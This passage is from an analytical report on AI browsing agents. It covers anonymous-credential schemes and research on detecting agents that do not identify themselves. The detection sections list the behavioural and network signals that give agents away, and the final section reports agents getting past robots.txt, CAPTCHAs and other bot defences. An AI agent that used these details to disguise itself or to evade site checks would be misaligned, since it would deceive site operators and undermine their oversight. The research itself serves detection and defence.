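Ordinary use still seems to follow human habits. In July 2025, Cloudflare recorded a clear daily cycle in requests from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's on-demand fetcher, which suggests that people were prompting the requests during the day. The browsing agents that Wang and colleagues tested typically took a few minutes per task, a pace a person could match. Neither finding rules out heavier use later, particularly by agents that run unattended.

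Defenders of unlabelled agents can answer that site operators should limit the behaviour they object to. A shop could allow each account thirty searches a minute, ask for confirmation of unusual orders, and suspend accounts that break these rules. The rules would apply equally to humans and agents, so the shop wouldn't need to tell them apart. Wu notes that Amazon's terms already let it close the accounts of customers who use agents against its rules, and that there is no sign in the court record that it has closed one for using Comet's assistant.

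Such limits deal with overload and some kinds of abuse, but not with Amazon's complaint about advertising. They are also hard to enforce on pages that need no login, where the site has little except the IP address to tell visitors apart. A whole office may share one address, and a bot operator can use thousands, so some engineers want visitors to carry anonymous tokens that a site can count instead of relying on addresses.

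## The case for proving good conduct without revealing identity

Supporters of anonymous tokens want sites to be able to limit each visitor's activity without knowing who or what the visitor is. Mozilla (2026) argues that bots do their harm by working "beyond human scale", so a site that could trust its visitors to stay within a limit would not need their names or proof of what software they run. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) makes a similar argument from the site owner's side. Sites want some bots and object to some humans, and the post's stated aim is to "prove behavior without proving identity".

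Cloud agents make the problem more pressing. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that the agents on one platform share a small range of IP addresses and run the same software, so a site that blocks one user's misbehaving agent may block everyone else's too. Web Bot Auth would let the site identify which platform sent a request, but Cloudflare thinks extending it to individual users would put their privacy at unacceptable risk.

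In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, MIT and many other institutions proposed a related credential that lets people show a website that they are real and not an AI, without showing who they are. A government or other trusted body would issue only one to each person.

Either way, an organisation has to vouch for somebody without being able to recognise that person's later visits. Blind signatures make this possible.

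### Blind signatures

In an ordinary digital signature, the signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an issuer signed admission tokens this way, it could keep a copy of each one and recognise it when the user presented it to a website. With a blind signature, the user disguises the token before the issuer signs it and removes the disguise afterwards.

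A small example with RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works. All the arithmetic is modulo 33, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the issuer's private key is 7. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it and seeing whether the result is the original number.

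1. The user picks a message, 4, and a secret blinding factor, 5.
2. The user cubes the blinding factor and multiplies it by the message. This gives 125 × 4 = 500, which leaves a remainder of 5. The user sends 5 to the issuer. (It equals the blinding factor only by coincidence.)
3. The issuer signs 5 by raising it to the power 7. The result is 78,125, which leaves 14, and the issuer sends this back.
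4. The user removes the blinding factor by dividing by 5. Modulo 33, this means multiplying by 20, because 5 × 20 leaves 1. The result is 14 × 20 = 280, which leaves 16.
5. The user now has a signature, 16, on the message 4. Anyone can check it, because 16 cubed is 4,096, which leaves 4.

The user cubed the blinding factor, 5, in step 2 so that it would turn back into 5 when the issuer raised the blinded message to the seventh power. The issuer's answer, 14, is therefore the real signature multiplied by 5, and only the user knows to divide by 5.

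The issuer's records contain 5 and 14. When 4 and 16 later appear at a website, the issuer can tell that the signature is its own but not which customer received it. A different customer who had chosen the message 2 and the blinding factor 13 would also have sent 5. Every message that has no factor in common with 33 fits the issuer's record with exactly one blinding factor, so the issuer cannot work out the message from the record, however much computing power it has. This protection requires customers to choose blinding factors at random, and it is useful only if the issuer signs for many people with the same key.

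Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, so real systems use numbers about 600 digits long. They also scramble the message before signing it, because otherwise a forger could pick any signature, cube it, and get a message that matches.

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is a protocol that uses blind signatures to create admission tokens. It began in 2018 as a way to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, from repeatedly solving Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024), published by the IETF, describes the overall design. An attester checks something about the user, for example that they solved a CAPTCHA. An issuer that trusts the attester then blindly signs a random string chosen by the user's software. The website accepts the string and its signature as a token if nobody has already spent it.

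Cloudflare's 2025 proposal makes the AI platform the attester. A user would log in to the platform and receive, say, 100 tokens an hour, and the agent would use one for each request. The website would learn that the request came from somebody within the platform's limit. The issuer could stop trusting a platform that allowed too many tokens.

Companies already use Privacy Pass on a large scale, though rarely to prove good conduct. Cloudflare handles billions of tokens a day, mostly for privacy relays, which hide users' IP addresses. Apple uses tokens to admit customers to its relay and its private cloud without linking their activity to them, and the search engine Kagi uses them for private searches. On the open web, iPhones running iOS 16 or later can present Apple's Private Access Tokens to skip some CAPTCHAs, and Cloudflare's own CAPTCHA replacement, Turnstile, counts a token as one signal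 among several. In its documentation, Cloudflare describes production uses of token-based rate limiting as "still in development."

Single-use tokens are a clumsy way to enforce limits. Two sites that received the same token could link the visits, so the user needs a new one every time, and each adds about half a kilobyte of traffic. A site also can't cancel tokens that an abuser already holds, so if someone with 100 tokens starts attacking on the second request, the other 98 still work.

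### Limits without names

An anonymous rate-limited credential (ARC) replaces the bundle of tokens with one credential that works a fixed number of times at each site (Faz-Hernandez, 2026, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*). The user's software holds a secret that the issuer has certified without seeing it. For each request, the software combines the secret, the site's name and a use number into a tag. If the limit is 100, only 100 use numbers are allowed, so the software can make only 100 different tags for that site. A 101st request would have to repeat a tag, which the site would detect. At another site, the same secret produces 100 unrelated tags.

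With each tag, the software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the tag comes from a certified secret and reveals nothing else. The tags look random to anyone who doesn't have the secret, so the site can't tell whether two requests came from the same user.

In Cloudflare's tests, a server issued an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses in 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster existing kind. But each use of the ARC credential took about 13 times as long to check. The IETF's working group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026, according to the record of IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had not found an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against quantum computers. Somebody who stored ARC tags today might be able to link them once such a computer existed. The blinding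 in the RSA example doesn't have this weakness, because the issuer's record fits every message equally well. Slides from the IETF (2026) describe a variant of ARC with similarly complete protection, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to the limit, which rules out high limits.

The anonymous credit token (ACT) works more like a prepaid card whose balance the shop can change but not read. The user's software proves that the balance is high enough, and the site returns a new credential with a lower balance. Since the credential is new and the balance is hidden, the site can't link one visit to the next.

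This lets a site stop an abuser it can't identify. The site can deduct more credits for suspicious requests. If a visitor starts with 100 credits, and the site deducts one for an ordinary page and 30 for a failed login, a customer can read 100 pages but password-guessing software can make only three wrong guesses. The site can also decline to return a new credential, which cuts the visitor off immediately. The IETF draft *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (February 2026) describes this as a way to shed harmful traffic without waiting for the credential to expire.

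An abuser could ask for a new credential, so those have to be limited too. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to do this. An attester vets a bot once, and the bot then proves anonymously to each site that it has passed. The proof contains a code calculated from the site's name and the current time period. A second attempt in the same period produces the same code, so the site can refuse it. The design relies on ARC for the credential and would now need a substitute. *Moving past bots vs. humans* mentions the possibility of getting ACT's properties from signature methods that the IETF has already standardised.

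### PACT

Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, is the most prominent attempt to bring these ideas to ordinary browsers. Cloudflare announced it on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. In Mozilla's design, an organisation that already has a relationship with the user can act as an "Anchor" and issue endorsements. The relationship might be a paid subscription, an account in good standing or a verified phone number. When the user visits a shop, the browser exchanges an endorsement for a credential with an adjustable balance, much like an ACT. The shop can issue that credential itself or leave that to a "Moderator" that serves many sites.

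An agent could carry its user's credentials and share the user's limit, or its operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its agents. Schlesinger, a Google engineer, reported that participants in a May 2026 PACT workshop regarded AI agents in browsers as user agents, so the plan for reducing friction covers them too.

PACT is still a proposal. In the June announcement, the companies committed to developing a protocol and submitting it for standardisation. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, confirmed at the end of July that nobody could use it. For agents, Cloudflare had shown only a demonstration in which a program received three credits and spent them to view a pizza menu.

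The partners also describe its purpose differently. In its announcement, Cloudflare says a token will prove that "a human is in the loop". Mozilla's design proves only that the visitor holds a valid credential and is below the site's limit. An agent that buys something while its user is asleep may be well within that limit, but it is hard to say that a human is in the loop. Mozilla's version would satisfy a site owner who cares about server load, but not an advertiser who pays for human attention, because an agent carrying its user's credential looks the same as the user.

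### Who vouches for whom

A limit is less effective the easier it is to get another credential, so much depends on who issues them. rud.is (2026), a blog whose author runs internet-wide measurements, accepts the cryptography but calls the choice of issuers "the whole ballgame". It argues that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare would all benefit if only a few companies could issue tokens.

Mozilla wants many Anchors, with each site choosing which to trust, but PACT's privacy protections make that harder. A shop that could see which Anchor had endorsed a visitor would learn where that visitor has an account, which could be a clinic or a dating site. PACT therefore reveals only that the endorsement came from one of the Anchors the shop trusts. This means the shop can't give visitors from a careful Anchor a higher opening limit than visitors from a careless one, so it has to set the limit for the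 least careful Anchor on its list. It also can't see directly which Anchor keeps vouching for abusers.

As a remedy, Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports that reveal only a combined score for each Anchor. Mozilla expects that sites without good information of this kind will accept only a few familiar Anchors, which could create the gatekeepers the design is meant to avoid. This seems the most likely way for PACT to go wrong, because a site owner gains little by accepting an unknown Anchor.

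Cloudflare describes the difficulty as a choice of two out of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. It says that no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable, and that doing so probably requires rules and somebody to enforce them. It considers decentralisation mandatory on the open web, but admits that nobody yet fully knows how to build a system with all three properties.

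### Lending and resale

Under PACT, people are supposed to lend their credentials to their own agents. A website can't distinguish this from someone selling a credential to a stranger who runs a scraper. rud.is predicts a market of "token farms" and brokers, much like the existing trade in home internet connections that make bots look like ordinary households.

A usage limit still works to some extent after someone sells a credential. If each credential allows 100 pages a day, a scraper that wants a million pages a day needs 10,000 credentials, and their price determines whether the scraping is worthwhile. ACT helps a little more because each credential works for only one request at a time, so buyers can't all use the same one at once. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap, and that two bots can pool their allowances if they visit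 different sites.

Personhood credentials are more vulnerable. Once an owner lends or sells one, it proves only that a person obtained it at some point. The one-per-person rule limits how many each seller can offer, but an enormous number of people could sell theirs.

The obvious defence is to tie credentials to hardware that is expensive to duplicate. Apple's Private Access Tokens do this by requiring the device to prove that it is genuine. rud.is expects PACT to move gradually in the same direction, because an issuer that limits tokens per user needs something stable to count them against. Mozilla replies that subscriptions, phone numbers and long-standing accounts are scarce enough. That is probably true for protecting a newspaper's pages from scrapers, but much less certain for concert tickets, where one successful purchase can pay for many credentials.

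### Visitors with nobody to vouch for them

Tying credentials to approved hardware shuts out anyone who doesn't own it. Mozilla objects to Apple's tokens because they require a device under its manufacturer's overall control. Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would also have certified the browser, so a site could have refused any browser not on its list. Cloudflare concedes that requiring an Apple or Google account would exclude users of less common platforms. A personhood credential that depended on a passport would exclude people without one.

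Cloudflare proposes judging such systems by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. It says "we should stop" if only devices from certain manufacturers qualify.

PACT would let visitors without an endorsement solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so Mozilla says at worst they would get today's experience. But Mozilla also says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. As more ordinary visitors carry tokens, bots will make up a growing share of the rest, and site owners will have good reason to make the fallback harder. rud.is calls this a "ratchet", in which each site grows a little more suspicious of visitors without tokens, though none decides to require them. The blog lists Tor users, people with old hardware, the Internet Archive and security researchers among those who could lose access.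 It calls for an explicit promise that sites will never penalise visitors for having no token. A standard could contain that promise, but it would be hard to tell whether a site was keeping it.

### Small groups and other clues

An anonymous credential hides its holder among everyone who could have presented it. This protects users well when a large platform vouches for ten million of them, but if a start-up vouches for the agents of its twelve customers, a site that knows which attester was involved can narrow the visitor down to one of those twelve. A dishonest attester can shrink the group further by signing each customer's credential with a different key. Rescorla and Barnes suggest public checks that everyone is getting the same keys, and note that a system can conceal the attester among several with similar policies.

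The protection also covers only the credential. Cloudflare acknowledges that IP addresses, cookies, accounts and timing can still link visits. A login identifies the account no matter which token the agent presents, so the protection helps most on pages that need no login.

### When one request does the damage

Limits work against harm that comes from volume. The agent that keeps booking and cancelling hotel rooms would run out of credits, which would spare the hotel most of the trouble without revealing whose agent it was. But no sensible limit would stop an agent from placing one fraudulent order or publishing one stolen document, because that takes only a few requests.

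If an agent misbehaved, the credential would not help find the person responsible. A blind issuer can name everyone who received a token, but unlike an operator that keeps a private record behind each agent ID, it can't match a particular token to a person. The site can't either. Rescorla and Barnes say their system doesn't support lists of banned bots or audits of a bot's behaviour. They also warn that attacks spread over many requests, such as trying stolen passwords on one account after another, become harder to spot when the requests can't be linked.

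Investigators would still have the IP address and, for a purchase, the account and the payment. A site could also accept an anonymous credential from a visitor comparing products and require a named account at checkout. Most shops already work roughly this way for people. Investigators would have the least evidence when a visitor can do serious damage without logging in or paying, for example by exploiting a security flaw in a public page.

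## Can websites recognise agents that do not identify themselves?

Amazon says it blocked Comet in August 2025, but for no more than a day. All three views depend on whether websites in general can block such agents for longer, though not on the same answer.

Supporters of compulsory disclosure need software that catches most undeclared agents and almost never mistakes a person for one. In the earlier example of a shop with a million visits, the result depended heavily on whether the software wrongly flagged 1% of people or 0.1%. For those who see an agent as its user's browser, unreliable detection is a good reason not to impose a duty to declare, because the duty would fall mainly on honest agents. But leaving the label off protects users much less if detection works, since sites can then turn agents away without it. The case for anonymous tokens is strongest if detection fails, because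 a site that can't tell agents from people has to limit everyone in the same way.

A site can look for an undeclared agent in three places: the connection, the browser, and what the visitor does on the page.

### The connection

The security firm FoxIO released JA4 in September 2023. The method condenses the browser's opening message, the Client Hello, into a short code. In *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, Bocharov and Martinetti break down the code for a version of Chrome on Linux, t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862.

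| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TCP, the web's older transport method (a q would mean the newer one, QUIC) |
| 13 | The newest encryption standard on offer is TLS 1.3 |
| d | The browser asked for a site by its domain name |
| 15 | The browser offers 15 encryption methods |
| 16 | It lists 16 extensions, which are optional features |
| h2 | It wants to use HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol |
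| 8daaf6152771 | A hash of the encryption methods, sorted |
| 02713d6af862 | A hash of the extensions, sorted, together with the signature methods |

A hash is a short code calculated from a longer text. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change to the text gives a completely different one.

JA4 sorts the lists so that shuffling them doesn't change the code. Its predecessor, JA3, which dates from 2017, hashed the extensions in the order they arrived. In early 2023 Google made Chrome shuffle that order, so a single copy of Chrome began to produce a different JA3 code on each connection.

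APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) explains that most custom programs use a standard library for encryption and therefore share that library's fingerprint. A scraper written in the Go programming language looks like other Go programs, even if its user-agent string identifies it as Chrome. But Comet's agent works inside a Chromium browser, so its connection has Chromium's fingerprint.

The codes also go out of date. Some Cloudflare customers blocked an unfamiliar JA3 fingerprint, then discovered it belonged to a new browser release. Bocharov and Martinetti add that fingerprints "can be easily spoofed". Cloudflare therefore supplements each JA4 code with statistics from its whole network, such as what share of the past hour's requests with that code came from browsers.

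### The browser and the machine

FP-Agent, a study by Wang and colleagues, covers both the browser and the visitor's behaviour. The researchers set up a honey site, a website built to record its visitors' traits, and gave each visitor a separate copy at a random address so they knew who made each visit. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits, split equally between booking a flight, adding keyboards to a shopping cart and posting a summary of a forum discussion. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 sessions.

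Scripts on the pages collected 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. A trait such as the operating system counts as several features, one for each possible value. The researchers trained a classifier to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each of the seven agents and one for humans. They used 80% of the sessions for training and the rest for testing.

They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses sessions or labels them wrongly. If it finds 90 of 100 Comet sessions and mislabels ten other sessions as Comet, its F1 for Comet is 0.9.

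With browser features alone, the average F1 was 0.82. Most of the mistakes were among agents that had run on the same computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude all ran on the researchers' MacBook Air, so their fingerprints matched, including the 1440×900 screen and eight processor cores. The classifier labelled them all as Atlas, the agent that appeared most often with that fingerprint in its training data.

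Cloud agents were easier to pick out because a provider's servers don't look much like a home computer. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores, only one font (Calibri), and an operating system that alternated between Linux and Mac. Manus usually reported Linux, and it had six cores, 4 GB of memory and no fonts. Skyvern ran locally but replaced some of the machine's real traits, so a MacBook set to Los Angeles time reported New York's time zone.

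Browser fingerprints are weak evidence of a local agent on a customer's own computer. Installing Claude for Chrome doesn't change the screen, the fonts or the processor. Comet had a distinct fingerprint, but on Windows the only difference was one font, Gill Sans.

### How agents type, scroll and click

Behaviour separated the eight classes almost perfectly. F1 was 0.9994 with behavioural features alone and 1.0 with both sets together.

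The differences come from the way a harness operates a browser. When a person types or moves a mouse, the browser reports each keystroke and movement to the page's scripts. A harness instead sends commands, such as "put this text in this field" or "click here", and the scripts receive only the events that each command triggers. The table shows how each visitor entered text, with average times in milliseconds.

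| Visitor | How it enters text | Gap between keys | Time each key is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Types | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Inserts long text directly, except the last 20 characters, which it types | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Types | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | Fills the field directly, but types if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 |
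| Comet | Pastes by command, on Windows after selecting the field with Ctrl+A | – | 3.0 |
| Atlas | Pastes by command | – | – |

Human typing is also much less regular than agents' typing. The gap between keys had a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds for the students and less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. People often press the next key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT Agent was also recognisable because it pressed Ctrl+V, the Windows and Linux paste shortcut, even when it reported that it was running on a Mac.

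Wang and colleagues could check two of these patterns against published source code. Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 milliseconds between keys, which is close to what they measured. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the page recorded a gap of 5.3 milliseconds and a hold of 10.2. The researchers think the browser queued keystrokes and then processed them in bursts. So an agent's timing can depend partly on how busy the browser is.

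Scrolling seems to depend on how the agent reads the page. An agent that works from the page's code can locate a button and jump straight to it, as Skyvern and Manus did most clearly. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll a little, take another picture and decide whether to continue, so it scrolls in short bursts. The students scrolled more smoothly, and generally further and for longer, although ChatGPT Agent exceeded them in both distance and duration.

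Mouse movement differed most clearly between the agents and the students. The students left a continuous trail between clicks, while none of the seven agents moved the pointer across the page. Each agent click consisted of one pointer movement at the target, followed immediately by the press and release.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers trained to distinguish AI agents from people and simulated bots. The agent data came from 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a popular browser-control tool. Four features were designed to detect the model pausing to read a page and then acting in a burst. The classifiers caught every agent session with or without these four features. It was enough to measure how often the mouse moved and how much the length of clicks varied. Both measurements reflect the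 browser-control software, so a different model in the same harness would probably leave similar traces, while the same model in a different harness might not.

That experiment covered only one model and one control tool. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent did ten other kinds of task. But removing the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, did not change the result.

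Choudhary and colleagues also found that classifiers with only two categories, people and bots, often misclassify agents as people. They trained four such classifiers without any agent sessions, and three of them labelled between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human, because agents don't behave quite like simple bots. Adding a third category for agents solved the problem.

### MARK

A second group repeated the exercise with a different selection of agents. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a system called MARK that combines the timing of requests, the connection, the headers and behaviour on the page. They tested three open-source agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each made 30 runs through seven pages, which presented five situations:

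- a form with a submit button that works, and an identical one whose button doesn't
- a panel the visitor has to scroll to find a button, which brings up more text
- a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel
- a quiz in which the labels in the page's code contradict the answers on the screen
- a button that takes between 1.5 and 3 seconds to respond

These situations are meant to show how an agent perceives a page. For instance, an agent that reads the code may find the hidden button without moving the pointer, and one that works from screenshots should answer the quiz from the visible text. In the experiment, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hidden button.

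Thirty people went through the same pages, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each. The classifier was a collection of 200 decision trees, each of which sorted visits by checking their features in sequence. The researchers trained it on 29 runs from each agent, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every run.

Average F1 was 0.74 using the connection, 0.79 using the headers, and 0.85 using the timing of requests. Behaviour alone was enough to identify every agent and person correctly, as was combining all four layers.

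The connection and headers never correctly identified Gemini (an F1 of zero) because its traffic was almost identical to Claude's and ChatGPT's. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A more ordinary possibility is that the agents ran in similar browsers set up for the experiment, since Anthropic and Google offer these tools to developers, who connect the model to their own browsers. If so, the fingerprint comes from the researchers' setup, and a website might never encounter it.

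Another of MARK's traits has a similar problem. Browser Use and Skyvern offered their encryption methods in a different order from the other agents. Chromium chooses this order according to whether the computer has special hardware for one of the methods, so the trait probably identifies the machine. (JA4 would miss it anyway, because it sorts the list.)

The headers contained better clues. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers formed an impossible combination. For example, one header would indicate a request for an image embedded in a page, while another indicated that the request came from no page. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents all sent the name "HeadlessChrome", which means Chrome running without a visible window. A site can detect that name without machine learning, but an agent's maker could easily change it.

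The three open-source agents all ran on the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, but were distinguishable by their behaviour every time. This fits Choudhary and colleagues' finding that the traces come mostly from the harness, although *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify the model from what an agent does on a page.

A site that wants to stop an agent also needs to recognise it quickly. MARK's F1 passed 0.6 after three requests, when the visitor may hardly have touched the page. The headers and the connection provided most of the useful evidence this early, and behaviour became more useful as it accumulated. FP-Agent took about a minute to approach its best score with all features and about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time most agents in that study would have finished the task. A site could use an early guess to ask for confirmation at checkout, but an F1 of 0.6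 is too low to justify blocking anyone.

### What the near-perfect scores show

In both experiments, the test visits came from the same website, computers and software versions as the training visits. For example, a classifier trained on Comet booking a flight on the researchers' Windows laptop was tested on Comet booking the same flight on the same laptop. Near-perfect scores on such a test show that the agents behaved consistently and differed from one another and from the people in the study, but they don't show how well the classifier would do in a real online shop.

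Wang and colleagues partly tested this by training on two tasks and testing on the third. With behaviour alone, F1 fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 in the shop and 0.63 on the flight booking. Mistaking Comet for Atlas lowers these scores, though that error wouldn't matter to a site that only wants to know whether an agent is present. Still, the drop shows how much of the original score depended on training and testing on the same task.

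With browser features added, F1 stayed above 0.93 in all three cases, and the researchers conclude that these features make the classifier more robust. This seems to be weak evidence of robustness, because the computers hadn't changed. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reanalysed the study's public data and found that browser and related technical traits separated agents from people almost perfectly on familiar devices, but only slightly better than guessing on unfamiliar ones.

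In both studies, a classifier could score well by learning to recognise particular computers instead of agents. In FP-Agent, a few machines produced all the agents' visits, while the students used their own computers. In MARK, all 30 people used one laptop belonging to the researchers, to keep participants' network addresses out of the logs. Kang and colleagues tried to rule this problem out by removing features that might reveal where a visit came from. F1 fell only slightly for the connection and the headers, and remained perfect for all layers together.

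That answers part of the objection, but the behavioural features also contain clues specific to the test site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last situation, the slow button, in all 30 of their runs, while the people had instructions to complete all seven pages. One of MARK's behavioural features records which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could separate these four of the six agents from people by checking for a skipped page, a clue no shop could use.

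Comparing the two studies also shows how quickly a fingerprint might become useless. ChatGPT's agent pasted its text in FP-Agent and typed it character by character in MARK. Claude filled in fields directly in one and typed in the other. Skyvern typed up to 20 characters of each entry in FP-Agent but pressed no keys when it filled in a form in MARK. The versions and setups were different, so both sets of observations can be right, but a detector that relied on ChatGPT's Ctrl+V would have needed another signal. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed even while Wang and colleagues were collecting data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test MARK on later versions or unseen configurations.

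Neither study can show that false alarms are rare enough for a disclosure rule. FP-Agent's classifier using all features correctly identified all of the roughly 110 human sessions in its test set. By the usual statistical standard, that result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%. At that rate, almost 27,000 of the 990,000 people in the shop example would be flagged. The real uncertainty is larger, because some sessions came from the same student. MARK included 30 human visits, so its false-alarm rate could be more than 9%.

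F1 also depends on the mix of visitors. Agents made about 93% of the visits in FP-Agent and 1% in the shop example. Suppose a detector catches every agent and wrongly flags 1% of people. In FP-Agent's data, it would flag about 7,000 agents and five people, for an F1 above 0.99. In the shop, the same detector would flag 10,000 agents and 9,900 people, for an F1 of 0.67.

The makeup of the human sample matters as much as its size. Wang and colleagues accept that undergraduates at one university are a narrow sample. When the classifier used all the features, the most important behavioural one was whether the visitor had pasted any text, but many people paste text too. Password managers also fill in fields without any keystrokes. A web page typically registers a tap on a phone as one pointer movement and a click in the same place, which is how the agents clicked. A good detector could learn to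 allow for all of this, but only after training on data from many such visitors.

FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. This comparison needs care because FP-Agent had trained on hundreds of visits from each agent to the same site, while Cloudflare's free controls mainly target known AI crawlers and fetchers. The controls did stop some requests from Anthropic's, Perplexity's and OpenAI's servers, but the agents in the browser still completed the tasks. The result shows that site owners shouldn't expect the free controls to stop browsing agents. The researchers didn't test the detection that Cloudflare sells to large customers.

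Still, some of the differences are likely to carry over to other sites. All seven agents in FP-Agent jumped the pointer straight to its target because of how browser-control commands work, not because of anything on the page. A website can probably recognise many current agents that use these commands and do not try to look human, if it can observe them for about a minute. It is not yet known how many customers it would mistake for agents, or how long the method would keep working as software is updated.

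### The test that would settle the question

In a better experiment, each participant would use the same computer throughout, doing some tasks by hand and leaving others to an agent (Comet or Claude for Chrome), so a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the machine. The participants should include people who use phones, password managers, dictation or screen readers.

The researchers would train the detector on one group of websites and test it on others, with people and devices that were not in the training data. They would also exclude some agents from training, then repeat the test a few months later on new versions of the agents without retraining the detector. Fayolle and colleagues have already tested agents against deployed defences on honey sites, which at least avoids judging a detector on the site where it was trained.

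Before the test, the researchers would set the detector to flag no more than 0.1% of people. They would then report what share of agents it caught, counting agents mistaken for people separately from agents mistaken for other agents. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 people if the detector flagged none of them, and more if it flagged a few. That is 100 times as many people as MARK had, but not many for a large shop.

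If the detector caught nine agents in ten under these conditions, a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be enforceable against those that don't disguise themselves. But if it also flagged 1% of human visitors, most of the visits a shop blocked would still come from its own customers.

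## Does detection hold up outside the laboratory?

FP-Agent and MARK tested detection on sites where the visiting agents were known in advance, and few of those agents tried to pass for a person. An online shop doesn't know which agents will visit or whether they will disguise themselves, and it bears the consequences when its software mistakes a customer for a bot. Websites have faced both problems for nearly thirty years, and no test for bots has stayed reliable for long.

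### From distorted letters to QR codes

In 1997 two groups independently thought of stopping bots by showing visitors a picture of distorted letters and asking them to read it. The name CAPTCHA dates from 2003. People could read the letters, but the programs of the time mostly couldn't. When programs could read them too, sites moved to questions about photographs and puzzles with pieces to drag into place. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of twenty years of these tests, describes successful attacks on every category it covers.

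Harder puzzles did not stop bot owners who paid people to solve them, in what *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) calls "sweatshop-like operations". Google's reCAPTCHA service came to rely less on puzzles. Its second version showed one only if the visitor's cookies and browser looked suspicious. The third shows no puzzle and scores every visitor in the background.

Proof-of-work is meant to deter mass scraping by making a visitor's browser finish a calculation before the page loads. The calculation takes a moment for one person, but the time adds up for a scraper loading a million pages. The developer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free program of this kind, in January 2025, after an Amazon crawler overloaded Iaso's server.

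Behavioural checks look at how a visitor arrived at a CAPTCHA answer as well as at the answer itself. They matter more now that language models can solve the puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Four models solved every text puzzle, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% across all ten kinds. Others did far worse (Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 35%), but these models date from early 2026, and today's agents probably do better. The tested models' success rates fell when the benchmark also required a plausible series of actions leading up to the answer.

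*Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes Google's newest test, which replaces the puzzle with a QR code that a suspicious visitor has to scan with a phone. Unlike the older tests, which checked what a visitor could do, this one also requires the visitor to have a phone.

### Nine defences against twelve tools

Fayolle and colleagues tested several of these defences against agents. They built ten copies of a small website with a clock on it, left one unprotected, and gave each of the others a different defence or combination of defences. Between 28 January and 24 February 2026 they sent twelve tools to the sites: three simple page-fetching programs, three browser-automation frameworks without a language model, and six agents. The sites received 1,449 visits in total, including 40 by people. Most of the agents had to load the page, fill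 in a three-field form and submit it. Crawl4AI, which mainly collects content, only had to report an ID shown on the page.

The researchers ran most of the agents with more than one model or mode, which gives 16 agent set-ups.

| Defence | How it works | Agent set-ups that got through |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | 16 of 16 |
| User-agent filter | Refuses known bot names | 16 |
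| Anubis | Proof-of-work | 16 |
| Turnstile | Cloudflare's mostly invisible check | 14 |
| Cloudflare's free bot controls | Block known AI bots and some suspicious traffic | 13 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Google's invisible scoring | 10 |
| Prosopo | A CAPTCHA that the visitor has to click | 4 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's controls | Combination | 10 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis | Combination | 4 |

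Two agents passed all nine. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, did so with both models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Claude for Chrome did so with Sonnet 4.5 but failed the Prosopo CAPTCHA with Opus 4.5.

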